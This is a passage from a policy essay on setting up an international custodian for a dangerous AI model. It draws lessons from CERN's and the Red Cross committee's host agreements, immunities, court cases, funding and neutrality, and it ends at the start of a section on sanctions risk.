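A treaty gives the organisation its own legal personality, so the organisation itself owns the servers and can make agreements with governments and bring claims against them. After assassins killed Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, in Jerusalem in 1948, the International Court of Justice advised that the UN itself could claim compensation from Israel, which had not yet joined. The judges pointed out that the UN's members made up the vast majority of states. A custodian with six members couldn't rely on that reasoning, and non-member governments might not recognise its legal status.

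An organisation's immunity usually covers only its functions. Under a 2004 treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), CERN is immune from lawsuits over its "official activities", with exceptions such as traffic accidents. Founders should therefore define a custodian's functions broadly. If its treaty mentioned only answering scientific questions, a judge might decide that the immunity didn't cover training a successor model.

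The same treaty makes CERN's documents inviolable "in whatever form", "wherever located and by whomsoever held". For a custodian, this wording would cover query logs on a rented server. A judge might not count weights as a document, but they are surely an asset, and another clause protects CERN's property and assets from seizure or interference by any branch of government.

These promises bind only the states that make them. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) left immunity to separate agreements with each member. For half a century, CERN had full protection only in its two host states, Switzerland and France. CERN (2007) recounted that its council began work on a treaty for the other 18 members in 2001, after the lack of full protection there had caused problems, and that the treaty came into force in 2007. A custodian's founders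 should put the immunities in the founding treaty, so that every state accepts them on joining.

### Immunity in court

National judges decide whether an organisation's immunity applies when someone sues it. Two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, worked for outside firms that placed them for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. When the work ended in 1990, they sued the agency in the German labour courts, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The courts upheld the agency's immunity. Waite and Kennedy then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them a trial.

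The court ruled unanimously for Germany in 1999. It accepted that international organisations need immunity to work without interference from individual governments. But it also asked whether the programmers had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights, and found that they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the firms that had employed them.

National judges have since used that test against organisations with weaker procedures. In 2009 Belgium's highest court ruled against the Western European Union, a defence organisation that had claimed immunity in a dispute with an employee, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court let the UN keep its immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to bring their claims. A small new organisation probably wouldn't get the same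 treatment as UN peacekeeping.

A custodian in Europe could lose its immunity over an ordinary dismissal. A dismissed engineer might persuade a judge that the internal appeals process was a sham, and then ask for emails and query logs as evidence. CERN's arrangements for settling disputes are easy to copy. CERN must put an arbitration clause in its contracts, and its staff can take disputes to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. A custodian would also need arbitrators it trusted to see secret material.

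In the United States, most international organisations get their immunity from a 1945 statute that treats them like foreign governments. Budha Ismail Jam and other villagers in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC) in Washington, where it is based. The IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station that the villagers said had damaged their land, water and fishing.

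The IFC argued that it still had the almost complete immunity that governments enjoyed in 1945. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. It held that because foreign governments had since lost their immunity for commercial activities, international organisations had lost it too, unless their charters granted them greater immunity. The villagers eventually lost because lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct in India.

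Selling answers to American laboratories would look commercial and could expose the custodian to American lawsuits, in which each side can often demand a large share of the other's documents. The custodian's treaty could promise fuller immunity, but an American judge would probably apply that promise only if the United States had accepted it. The custodian could lower the risk by giving its answers away, but it would lose some income.

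### Visa refusals at the UN

Under a 1947 agreement, the United States must not impede the travel of people with official business at the UN in New York, and must give them visas promptly. In November 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, citing terrorism. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the refusal broke the agreement. The General Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

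In August 2025, weeks before the Assembly's main annual debate, the US State Department refused or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video. The United States has long maintained that the 1947 agreement lets it exclude people on security grounds. The UN could not get it to change its mind in either dispute.

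The Assembly could hold its debates by video or in another city. A custodian would have more trouble, because some of its work has to happen next to the machines. Suppose five people from five countries hold keys to the model, and four must be in the room to unlock it after a restart. A host could keep the system locked by refusing visas to two of them, without sending anyone into the building. The custodian could reduce this risk by choosing key-holders who already live in the host country and by asking for residence permits that last as long as the job.

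### Power cuts, theft and pressure on members

An institution with inviolable premises still depends on its host country for electricity. During the energy crisis of 2022, CERN began its winter shutdown two weeks early to ease the strain on the French grid, which supplies most of its power. The UN's agreement with the United States requires the American authorities to treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies if public services fail. A custodian would want the same promise, and its own generators in case the host broke it.

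Immunity also did not stop hackers from breaking into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna in 2019. The UN kept the theft from the public until The New Humanitarian, a news outlet, reported it in January 2020. Its immunity exempted it from the laws that require companies to disclose such breaches. A custodian's treaty should therefore require the custodian to tell its members about any theft, even if no national law does.

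A powerful state can also influence an organisation through its other members. In April 2002, the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, whom the members had re-elected unanimously two years earlier. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have meant inspections there.

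The United States paid about 22% of the organisation's budget. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss its director, Bustani, with 43 abstaining. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then someone else had the job. A custodian's director who refused a powerful member's request could be dismissed in the same way, even if Dutch, Swiss or Canadian officials kept to their host agreement.

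### How CERN came to Geneva

Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* traces the idea for the laboratory to a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949 and a UNESCO resolution in Florence in 1950. In February 1952, European governments set up a provisional council to plan it. That October the council chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands and a site near Paris. Geneva was central and already hosted international organisations, and Switzerland had stayed out of the Second World War.

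Communists in Geneva then forced a cantonal vote on the plan, warning that nuclear research would endanger Swiss neutrality. In June 1953, voters backed the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332. If founders choose Switzerland for an AI custodian, residents might demand a vote on that too. Public approval would be harder to win than it was for basic physics, because the custodian itself would be calling the AI too dangerous to release.

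Governments signed the convention on 1 July 1953. It would come into force once seven states had ratified it, provided that they covered at least 75% of the budget and included Switzerland, the host country. CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research* dates its entry into force to 29 September 1954, when France and West Germany ratified. These conditions kept CERN from starting work without most of its money or before its host had accepted the treaty.

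The convention confines CERN to basic research on high-energy particles and related work. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. All members have to accept any amendment, so a majority can't turn the laboratory to weapons research during a war. A custodian could protect its own list of forbidden uses the same way. But one state could also veto adding a use whose danger nobody had foreseen, so the list would have to be correct from the start.

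### The agreements with Switzerland and France

CERN signed its Swiss host agreement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955), on 11 June 1955, with effect from 3 May. The agreement bars Swiss officials from entering CERN's premises without the express consent of its director-general, and no public authority may search or confiscate its property. Switzerland must help members' representatives, and people of any nationality whom CERN invites, to enter the country regardless of its relations with their governments.

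By 3 May 1955, CERN's convention had been in force for seven months. An institution that guards a powerful AI should have its agreement with the host country in force before the AI's weights arrive, because backdated immunity can't undo a search that has already happened.

Other terms suit a physics laboratory better than a custodian. CERN regularly gives the Swiss foreign ministry a list of its staff, with their dates of birth, nationalities, Swiss addresses and job grades. A spy in the ministry could use such a list to decide whom to approach. Swiss employees also remain liable for military service unless they are on a short list that both sides have agreed. If the custodian's Swiss engineers were not on that second list, it could lose them in a mobilisation, when it would need them most.

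The security clause is more serious, because nothing in the agreement limits the Swiss government's right to take all useful precautions for the country's security. The government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow, and the two must then agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but the government could act before making contact. The clause would easily cover an order like the Swiss one to destroy the Tinner family's nuclear files.

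The 2004 treaty gives CERN's other members a similar right. In a fire or other disaster, it also lets officials assume the director-general's consent to enter if they have no time to ask. A custodian should negotiate narrower wording. For instance, the agreement might let the host disconnect the building from the internet in an emergency, but never let it copy a file or remove a disk.

If talks on revising the Swiss agreement fail, either side can end it with two years' notice. That might be enough time to build a data centre in another country. Disputes about the agreement go to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the president of the International Court of Justice chooses the chairman if those two can't agree on one.

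In 1965 CERN extended its site across the border into France and signed a separate agreement with France. France and Switzerland also made a convention with each other about the site that year. A later treaty published by the United Nations cites an article that lets each host intervene in the other's part of the site in specified circumstances. A custodian that built across a border might therefore have to deal with both countries' police in the same part of its site.

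### Votes and budget shares

Each of CERN's 25 members, including the hosts, has one vote in its council. Contributions depend on national income. CERN put total contributions for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0%, Switzerland 3.8% and Estonia 0.2%.

Most decisions at CERN need a simple majority of the members voting. The thirteen members that contribute least provide only 12.5% of the money together, but could outvote the other twelve. Appointing a director-general or expelling a member that breaks its obligations requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 17. Admitting a new state requires a unanimous vote.

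Members' contributions count for more in the Finance Committee, which advises the council. To recommend approval of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed a majority of members that also paid at least 51% of contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, just short of the share needed to block such a recommendation, and Italy's 9.6% would take them well past it.

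One vote per state suits a custodian because neither the host nor the biggest payer can control it. A big payer can still threaten to leave. A CERN member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following financial year. If Germany gave notice in June 2027, CERN would have 18 months to prepare for the loss of about 250 million francs a year. According to CVCE, Yugoslavia left in 1962 and Spain in 1969 for financial reasons, though Spain later returned. CERN's council may cap any state's share of contributions, and a custodian should probably set a low cap in the treaty itself.

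### The break with Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it had observer status and a cooperation agreement. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with the laboratory before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, the council suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations with the country. Later that month it approved the management's decision to stop exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia and to comply with all applicable sanctions. In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 with Belarus and on 30 November 2024 with Russia. Scientists of either nationality could stay if an institution elsewhere employed them.

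The convention has no rule on neutrality, so the members were free to decide what CERN's peaceful purpose required. In its resolution *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (June 2022), the council cited the ban on military work and stated that aggression by one country against another went against CERN's values. Switzerland's neutrality gave Russian institutes no special protection, because Switzerland had one vote, like every other member. A treaty-based custodian would be no more neutral than a majority of its members wanted.

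The council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, differently. The institute is an intergovernmental organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. In June 2024 the council decided not to end that agreement at its January 2025 expiry date, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024). The restrictions of 2022 still apply. Existing projects may continue only with scientists who were already involved.

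Critics argue that the institute is international mainly on paper. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, told Physics Today that the institute works with at least 78 sanctioned Russian institutes. Nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. President Putin visited it for a meeting on defence and security a week before the council's decision. Hannes Jung, a retired German physicist, replied that the agreement keeps a channel open for the future.

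Both points have some force for particle physics, where such a channel does little harm. For a custodian, Hryn'ova's objection is much stronger, because a government that had lost access could send its questions through an international institute it paid for. The custodian's rules should therefore depend on who funds and staffs a user, not on its legal form.

CERN could afford the break, which cost it 2.3 million francs a year towards running the experiments (about 0.2% of what its members now contribute) and about 50 million francs' worth of equipment and other help over several years. It gave almost a year's notice. About 90 scientists stayed by finding posts elsewhere, and roughly 100 doctoral students kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses. A custodian couldn't be so generous with a state it suspected of building weapons, though it could perhaps keep answering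 requests from that country's hospitals.

### Where the comparison fails

CERN publishes its results, whereas a custodian has to keep the AI's weights and some of its answers secret. A thief could learn little at CERN that isn't already in journals, so the laboratory can let in thousands of visiting scientists. Publication also makes the ban on military work believable, because outsiders can check what the laboratory does with its money and staff. They would have to take the same promise from a custodian on trust.

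Members could inspect the query logs instead, but each inspector is another person who might steal something. If ten members sent two inspectors each, a custodian with 60 staff would be giving 20 outsiders access to its secrets. Secrets are also hard to keep once member governments have them. The restricted reports on Iran that the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna sends to its members usually reach news agencies within hours. A custodian should let members vote on rules and see summaries, but withhold the weights and raw logs from all of them.

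CERN's rules for closing down would be dangerous for a custodian. If CERN dissolves, the state where it has its seat takes charge of the liquidation, and the members share any surplus. For a custodian, the same clause would put the weights in the host's hands. CERN also dissolves automatically if it falls below five members, so a state that wanted the weights might gain by persuading others to leave. The custodian's treaty should specify who would destroy the weights or which institution would receive them, and other members should be present for the destruction or transfer.

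### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan for a CERN-like AI institution. It proposes an EU body known as a joint undertaking, with €30–35 billion for the first three years. EU and neighbouring countries would found it together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and join only less sensitive research. The institution would publish its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to selected companies, and act as custodian of the most dangerous, keeping them on its own servers.

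The proposal for the Centre does not specify a site. Sensitive work would take place in one central facility with "very specific locational requirements", and members could divide the other computing centres among themselves. The legal form still narrows the choice, because an EU body would almost certainly have its seat in an EU country. It would also have to follow EU sanctions. EU governments could amend its founding regulation without giving Canada or Switzerland a vote, so the three non-EU founders would have less protection than members of a treaty organisation.

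*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to keep up on their own with the United States and China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint, which envisages a few core facilities, fewer than there are members. It names no host. The founders would choose one and decide whether to license the models, release them or run them centrally. Bengio, a co-author, has separately suggested a network of laboratories.

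The paper advises the partnership to avoid computers located in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies, which is sensible advice for a custodian too. But it concedes that the plan relies on chips sold mostly by American companies. It also says the partnership would strengthen its members' military capabilities, so the partnership would lack the clause that did most to make CERN acceptable in a neutral country. Outsiders would see a custodian founded on this model as a laboratory serving one side.

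In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed another version, in which countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project to develop AI safely and in the global interest. Brundage allowed for several sites and didn't settle on a host. Companies would bring engineers and chips that governments lack, but the leading AI companies outside China are American. A project that began with their staff and data centres would at first be under American law, wherever it later put its head office.

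Leaving the site open makes it easier to win governments' support for a proposal, but they still have to choose a site eventually. The partners in ITER, an international fusion reactor, spent about 18 months deadlocked between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for a larger share of the jobs and contracts. The founders of a custodian could offer the losing countries similar compensation, such as a backup site or the right to nominate the first director.

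### How long ratification takes

The Centre for Future Generations rejects a treaty mainly because it would take too long. It points out that EuroHPC, an EU joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Treaties vary widely in speed, and some have been nearly as quick once states had signed them.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER agreement | November 2006 | October 2007 | 11 months |
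| CERN convention | July 1953 | September 1954 | 15 months |
| Square Kilometre Array telescope | March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 months |
| CERN immunities treaty | March 2004 | February 2007 | Almost 3 years |
| International Criminal Court | July 1998 | July 2002 | 4 years |

These times leave out the negotiations, which can add years. The number of ratifications required also makes a large difference. The criminal court needed 60, while CERN needed seven. A custodian with five or six founders might take about two years if they had already agreed on the site. Even an EU body that is created quickly may not work quickly. The Centre cites EU auditors who found that EuroHPC had recruited only 36 staff by the end of 2023, five years after its launch.

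Work on CERN began under the provisional agreement of February 1952. Scientists started designing the accelerator, and the council chose the site almost two years before the convention came into force. States could set up a custodian in the same way, with a short agreement that created a planning office and funded the building. If the AI already existed, someone would have to look after it in the meantime, probably a private body protected only by local law.

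## The Red Cross committee: how a private body keeps or loses its neutrality

A private body can get strong legal protection if states value its work enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is an association under Swiss law. No treaty founded it, and it has no member states. Yet it has immunity in Switzerland, its archives are inviolable, and it can refuse to give evidence to international criminal courts. It also has long experience of serving both sides in a war, a skill the AI's custodian would have to learn.

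### How a Geneva association came to have a treaty role

Five Swiss citizens founded the committee in Geneva in 1863 without intending to do relief work themselves. By the committee's own account, people saw the Red Cross societies of countries at war as too close to their governments, so the societies asked the committee to send its own staff. Governments later wrote this role into treaties. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, let the committee visit prisoners of war and offer help to all sides.

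The ICRC's governing body, the Assembly, still consists only of Swiss citizens, although the staff have more than 150 nationalities. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that people from a neutral country are less likely to have a stake in a war, and that warring parties find it easier to confide in an organisation led by such people. It acknowledges that some critics consider the rule a relic of the 19th century.

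The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private Geneva foundation that mediates in armed conflicts, has obtained similar protection without a treaty role. Its agreement with the Swiss government guarantees its independence and makes its archives inviolable. Founders could cite this agreement if Swiss officials said that private bodies never get such terms.

### The agreement of 1993

The ICRC signed its host agreement, the *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* (1993), on 19 March 1993. Several of its terms would suit a custodian better than CERN's:

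- The government guarantees the ICRC "independence and freedom of action".
- Officials may not enter its premises without consent, even if someone else owns the building.
- Its archives, documents and "data media" are inviolable wherever they are. That wording should cover a disk that holds model weights.
- No authority may expropriate or requisition its property, even when another company is holding it.
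- Staff keep their immunity for what they said and did in their jobs after they leave.
- Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what the ICRC does.

The last term protects the host, but it could also help a custodian. If an Indian ministry complained about an answer the custodian gave to Pakistan, the Swiss government could reply that it had no part in the decision, and would have less reason to interfere in the next one.

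CERN's agreement lets Switzerland take any useful precaution for its own security. The ICRC's agreement has no such clause and only requires the two sides to cooperate in preventing abuse. Founders should therefore start negotiations from the ICRC's text. Swiss officials will probably object, reasonably, that a dangerous AI threatens national security in a way that a relief organisation doesn't.

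One exception to the immunity lets ICRC employees sue over their jobs in the Swiss courts. This avoids the argument other organisations have had with their staff over whether they offer a fair alternative to the courts. The archives stay inviolable, so a custodian with the same terms could let a dismissed engineer sue without opening its query logs. Either side can end the agreement with two years' notice, as with CERN's agreement.

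Swissinfo's *Switzerland and ICRC update HQ accord to boost ‘capacity for action’* reported that Switzerland and the ICRC amended their headquarters agreement in November 2020, mainly on staff social security and data protection. The FDFA's *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (2020) explained that warring parties must be able to give the ICRC information without their enemies using it against them. Legal protection doesn't stop hackers, however, and in January 2022 the ICRC announced that intruders had broken into its data.

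### The right not to testify

In 1999, prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wanted a former ICRC translator to testify against Blagoje Simić and other Bosnian Serbs, but the ICRC objected. According to IWPR's *Red Cross* (1999), the translator had accompanied ICRC staff to detention centres and exchanges of civilians, and had contacted the prosecutors to offer evidence.

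On 27 July the judges ruled that the translator could not testify. The majority held that the ICRC has an absolute right under customary international law to keep its information out of court. According to the ICTY's summary, judges may not weigh this right against the interests of justice. The majority reasoned that the ICRC needed confidentiality to do the work that states had given it, and noted that 188 states had ratified the Geneva Conventions. Judge David Hunt agreed to exclude the translator but thought courts should weigh confidentiality against the importance of the evidence.

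The International Criminal Court later wrote a similar privilege into its rules. Its judges can't compel current or former ICRC staff to disclose what they learned at work unless the ICRC agrees or has already published the information. If the judges consider the information very important, they must consult the ICRC, which can still refuse. Prosecutors may get the same facts from someone else.

A custodian would want this right because its former employees will still remember users' questions long after they leave. But the ICTY based the right on a mandate that nearly every state had accepted, so a new institution would have to obtain the right in writing from each state. It would also need to remain free to speak, for example if it found preparations for a massacre in its logs.

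### What the ICRC does to stay neutral

The ICRC takes no position on who is right in a war. It looks at how each side treats prisoners and civilians, and normally raises violations in private with whoever is responsible. It talks to any armed group that controls territory, without recognising the group's claims, and gives aid according to need.

In return, the committee gets access that others can't. In May 2025, both sides of the conflict in eastern Congo asked it to act as an intermediary. It helped move 1,359 disarmed government soldiers and their families nearly 2,000 kilometres from Goma, across the front line, to Kinshasa. Neither side would have trusted the other to arrange the journey.

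The ICRC does speak publicly in some cases, such as when private talks have repeatedly failed and serious violations continue. It can also lose trust without breaking any of its own rules. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, false stories about the ICRC spread online, partly because of its contacts with Russian officials, as Swissinfo reported in *what can the Red Cross do and not do in Ukraine?*

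A neutral custodian would serve users from all sides under the same rules, keep their questions confidential, and stay out of their disputes. The ICRC's history shows that confidentiality can go badly wrong.

### The decision of October 1942

In the summer of 1942, the Committee considered a public appeal on the conduct of the Second World War. According to *Dialogue with the past*, a speech Bugnion gave in 2002 as an ICRC director, the draft covered air raids on civilians, the tightening blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and prisoners of war whom the existing convention did not protect. The draft was hardly one-sided, since Germany could have read the first two points as criticism of the Allies.

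The Swiss historian Jean-Claude Favez, who was given free access to the ICRC's archives by the ICRC itself, found that 21 of the 23 Committee members supported an appeal that autumn, according to Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period*. But the Committee decided against an appeal at its meeting on 14 October, after Philipp Etter, who belonged to both the Committee and the Swiss government, had spoken against it. Switzerland was almost surrounded by territory that Germany and its allies controlled.

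Bugnion concludes that Etter "certainly helped to tip the scales" the way the government wanted, and that some members were afraid of embarrassing the Swiss authorities. But he also gives reasons unrelated to the government. Even the appeal's strongest supporters expected it to change nothing, and members feared it would endanger the ICRC's work with prisoners of war. Favez (1989), in *1942: the International Committee of the Red Cross, deportations and camps*, emphasised that the Committee was used to diplomacy, which was useless against the camps, and that it seemed unable to switch to public denunciation.

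The Committee might therefore have stayed silent without any pressure from the government. Still, the government got the result it wanted without issuing an order because one of its ministers sat on the Committee, and no host agreement protects an institution from that kind of influence.

People disagree about whether an appeal would have saved anyone. Jacques Moreillon, the ICRC official who hired Favez, doubted it, and wrote that in October 1942 the ICRC had "mostly indirect and incomplete information", according to JTA's *Red Cross admits failing to save Jews during war*. But Bugnion has no doubt that senior officials knew of the genocide by the summer of 1942. On 7 November Carl Burckhardt, one of those officials, told the American consul about an order from Hitler to make Germany "free of Jews", and said this could mean only one thing.

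Bugnion's harshest criticism is that the ICRC was also timid in private. It mostly left protests to its local delegations, and its leaders did not make high-level appeals on the victims' behalf until the second half of 1944. Confidentiality can justify public silence only if the institution uses its private access forcefully. A custodian that quietly refused to answer a government's questions about a weapon, and then did nothing else, would make the same mistake.

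Bugnion adds that the ICRC later redesigned its relationship with Switzerland to secure its independence. The ICRC also seems more willing to make general appeals. On 2 December 2026, the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement published a "solemn appeal" to uphold the rules of war.

### Who pays for the ICRC

The ICRC depends heavily on governments for money. In 2024 it received just over 2.04 billion Swiss francs, 90% of it from governments and the European Commission. The ICRC's *Annual Report 2025 Overview* put the 2025 total at 1.76 billion, almost 15% less. The Commission and 72 governments provided 84% of that. The ICRC spent 1.94 billion that year, about 180 million more than it received. Donors tied just over half of their contributions to particular countries or uses.

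Most of the money comes from a much smaller group, the Donor Support Group, which is open to governments and international bodies that give at least 10 million francs a year in cash. The ICRC's *DSG events* (2026) shows that the group's share of contributions has ranged from about 81% to 95%. Its members regularly discuss operations and policy with the ICRC. Every host of its annual meetings since 1998 has been European, except the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. An official in Moscow or Khartoum could reasonably question whether anyone in those discussions represents their side.

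The group's members have also been cutting aid. In November 2025 the ICRC reduced its 2026 budget by 17% to 1.8 billion francs and cut about 2,900 positions, roughly 15% of its staff, according to GDN Online, which reported that the United States, the top donor, was among those reducing support. The United States had historically paid 20–25% of the budget, according to Ahram Online's *The expanding global role of the ICRC*. In September 2026, the ICRC warned in its *Renewed Appeal 2026* that chronic underfunding increasingly threatened its ability to help people "in a principled and effective manner". In December it appealed for 1.9 billion for 2027.

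Switzerland hosts the ICRC and also donates to it. A Swiss government memo listed in Dodis' *CICR, vol. IV*, dated four days after the signing of the 1993 agreement, records a meeting with the ICRC's president that dealt only with money, in particular the Swiss contribution to the headquarters budget.

### Four rules for a custodian

Etter's double role suggests that no serving minister, official or officer of any country should sit on the custodian's board, and that former ones should wait several years before joining. The ICRC's all-Swiss Assembly is a poor model because a new custodian in Geneva could offer doubters only its members' nationality as evidence of neutrality, without the ICRC's record of more than 160 years. On a board of nine, a limit of two members per country and four per military alliance would prevent any one country or alliance from having a majority. If the custodian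 needed public bodies as members to qualify for Swiss immunity, those bodies could approve the budget and leave decisions about users to the board.

The second rule is to limit any one state's share of the funding. A cap of 15% would require at least seven funders. If the custodian spent 50 million francs a year, it would lose at most 7.5 million a year if one funder left, and a reserve of 30 million would cover the gap for four years. But if allied states that together paid 60% withdrew at once, the same reserve would last one year. So the custodian should also cap the combined share of each alliance, and accept no money tied to particular users.

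An endowment would help more, but it is expensive. The ICRC has had one since 1931, run by the Foundation for the ICRC. At a 3% return, a custodian would need 500 million francs to cover a bare minimum of 15 million a year. That is more than twice what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

Third, all users should have the same fees, waiting times and guardrail thresholds. Funders should get no priority. Reviewers could first judge a question without knowing who had asked it, and then check whether the user posed a particular danger. If sanctions or export controls forced the custodian to exclude someone, it should name the law publicly so that nobody mistook the exclusion for its own choice.

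Equal terms can still produce unfair results. The ICRC made no distinction between Jews and other people, Favez writes in *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*, but "The trouble was, others did." Similarly, a custodian might give a health ministry a treatment without asking whether the ministry would withhold it from a minority. The custodian's terms should require users to share the benefits of medical answers without discrimination, though it would have trouble checking that they did.

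Finally, the custodian needs a public rule on refusals that states which kinds of questions it refuses, who decides, and how users can appeal. It should also publish the number of refusals it makes each year. It should not explain individual refusals in detail, because a weapons designer could learn from a precise reason which idea was promising.

The same rule should specify when the custodian will break confidentiality. Suppose the custodian saw signs in its logs that a government was preparing to release a virus. The board could commit in advance to confronting that government privately, warning the likely victims within a fixed number of days, and going public if the warning failed. Users would know the limit on confidentiality before they asked anything, and a friendly minister would find it harder to talk the board out of acting. The host agreement should protect this right to speak,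 and could borrow wording from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's agreement, which grants the Centre freedom of discussion, decision and publication on Swiss territory.

### Two states at war ask the same question

Suppose two states are firing missiles at each other, and both ask the custodian how to intercept more of them. Using the answer requires a type of radar that only the first state has. Each side fires 100 missiles and intercepts 60 of the other's. With the answer, the first state could intercept 90, while the second would still intercept 60.

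| Custodian's decision | Missiles that hit the first state | Missiles that hit the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 40 | 40 |
| Answer both | 10 | 40 |

If the custodian answers both states, it treats them equally but gives the first a large advantage. The first state could also attack more freely, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. If the custodian refuses both, 30 more missiles hit the first state's cities, and its government will say the custodian has sided with the enemy.

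The custodian could try to make the effects equal by designing a different defence for the second state, but it would then be a military adviser to both. It would have to estimate the strength of each army, and both states would have good reason to mislead it. Applying the same rules to both is more realistic, and the law of state neutrality takes a similar approach to private arms sales.

But the custodian could apply equal rules either by answering both or by refusing both. It should choose before any war begins, when nobody knows which side the rule will favour. A sensible rule would be to refuse questions about weapons and missile defences from states at war, but still answer their questions about air-raid warnings, shelters and treating the wounded. In this example, people would die as a result of the rule. States could also get around part of it by asking in peacetime, so the custodian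 might need to refuse some of these questions then as well.

Medical answers are easier to handle. If only one side could make an antidote to a nerve agent, the custodian could give the recipe to a company in a third country, and the ICRC could deliver the drug to hospitals on both sides. Even then, an army with the antidote might be more willing to use the nerve agent.

### The objection that knowledge is power

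Critics can object that the ICRC is the wrong model because food and bandages keep people alive, while a scientific tool changes the balance of power whoever receives it. A better battery, for example, can power ambulances or drones. Governments also agreed in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that offers of impartial relief do not count as interference in a war, but they have no such agreement about answers from an AI.

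Relief affects wars too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. When a surgeon saves a wounded soldier, that soldier may return to the front. States accept this because both sides can expect the same treatment and would rather have a neutral surgeon than none. Rivals might accept a custodian for a similar reason if the likely alternative was one of them controlling the AI alone.

However, a new weapon might decide a war, which medical aid rarely does, so the best reply is to limit what a neutral custodian offers. It could publish the AI's safe answers to everyone at the same time, as CERN does with its results, and refuse the most dangerous ones to everyone, including its host and its funders. This would stop any state from buying a secret lead through the custodian, but it would also make the custodian less attractive to the governments whose money it needs.

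Countries with more laboratories and factories would still gain more from the published answers. The custodian could give poorer countries extra help using the answers, much as the ICRC sends more aid where the need is greater. A rich country might call that favouritism, so the custodian should publish the criteria for extra help before anyone applies.

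## Preparing for sanctions

A custodian that treats all countries alike will sooner or later refuse a request from a powerful one, and that country may respond with sanctions. Its government puts the custodian on a list, and banks, cloud companies, insurers and some of the staff then leave because they fear penalties. Immunity is little help, because the government can do this without entering the building or winning a case in court.

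### How a listing stops an organisation

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the most powerful sanctions list and can add a name without a judge's approval. The target can ask OFAC to remove its name, or sue, but the sanctions normally apply in the meantime.

American citizens and companies must freeze any of the target's property that they hold and stop dealing with the target unless they have a licence. The ban also covers companies that are at least half owned by listed persons, so a listed custodian couldn't avoid the ban by opening a subsidiary.

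Foreign companies also have reasons to stop serving a listed client. If a foreign bank sends the client's dollars through New York, the US government can prosecute the bank. Under what are called secondary sanctions, it can also list a foreign company for supporting the client, even if no dollars or Americans were involved.

In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from a custodian's account. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a penalty that large would cost it about $900,000 on average, so closing the account makes business sense, whatever the bank thinks of the sanctions.

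Small suppliers also have reason to worry about sanctions, including the freight companies that would carry a custodian's replacement servers. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the freight company Pegasus Worldwide Logistics agreed to pay $175,015, partly because it had helped import a machine from a sanctioned company.

### The sanctions on the court's officials

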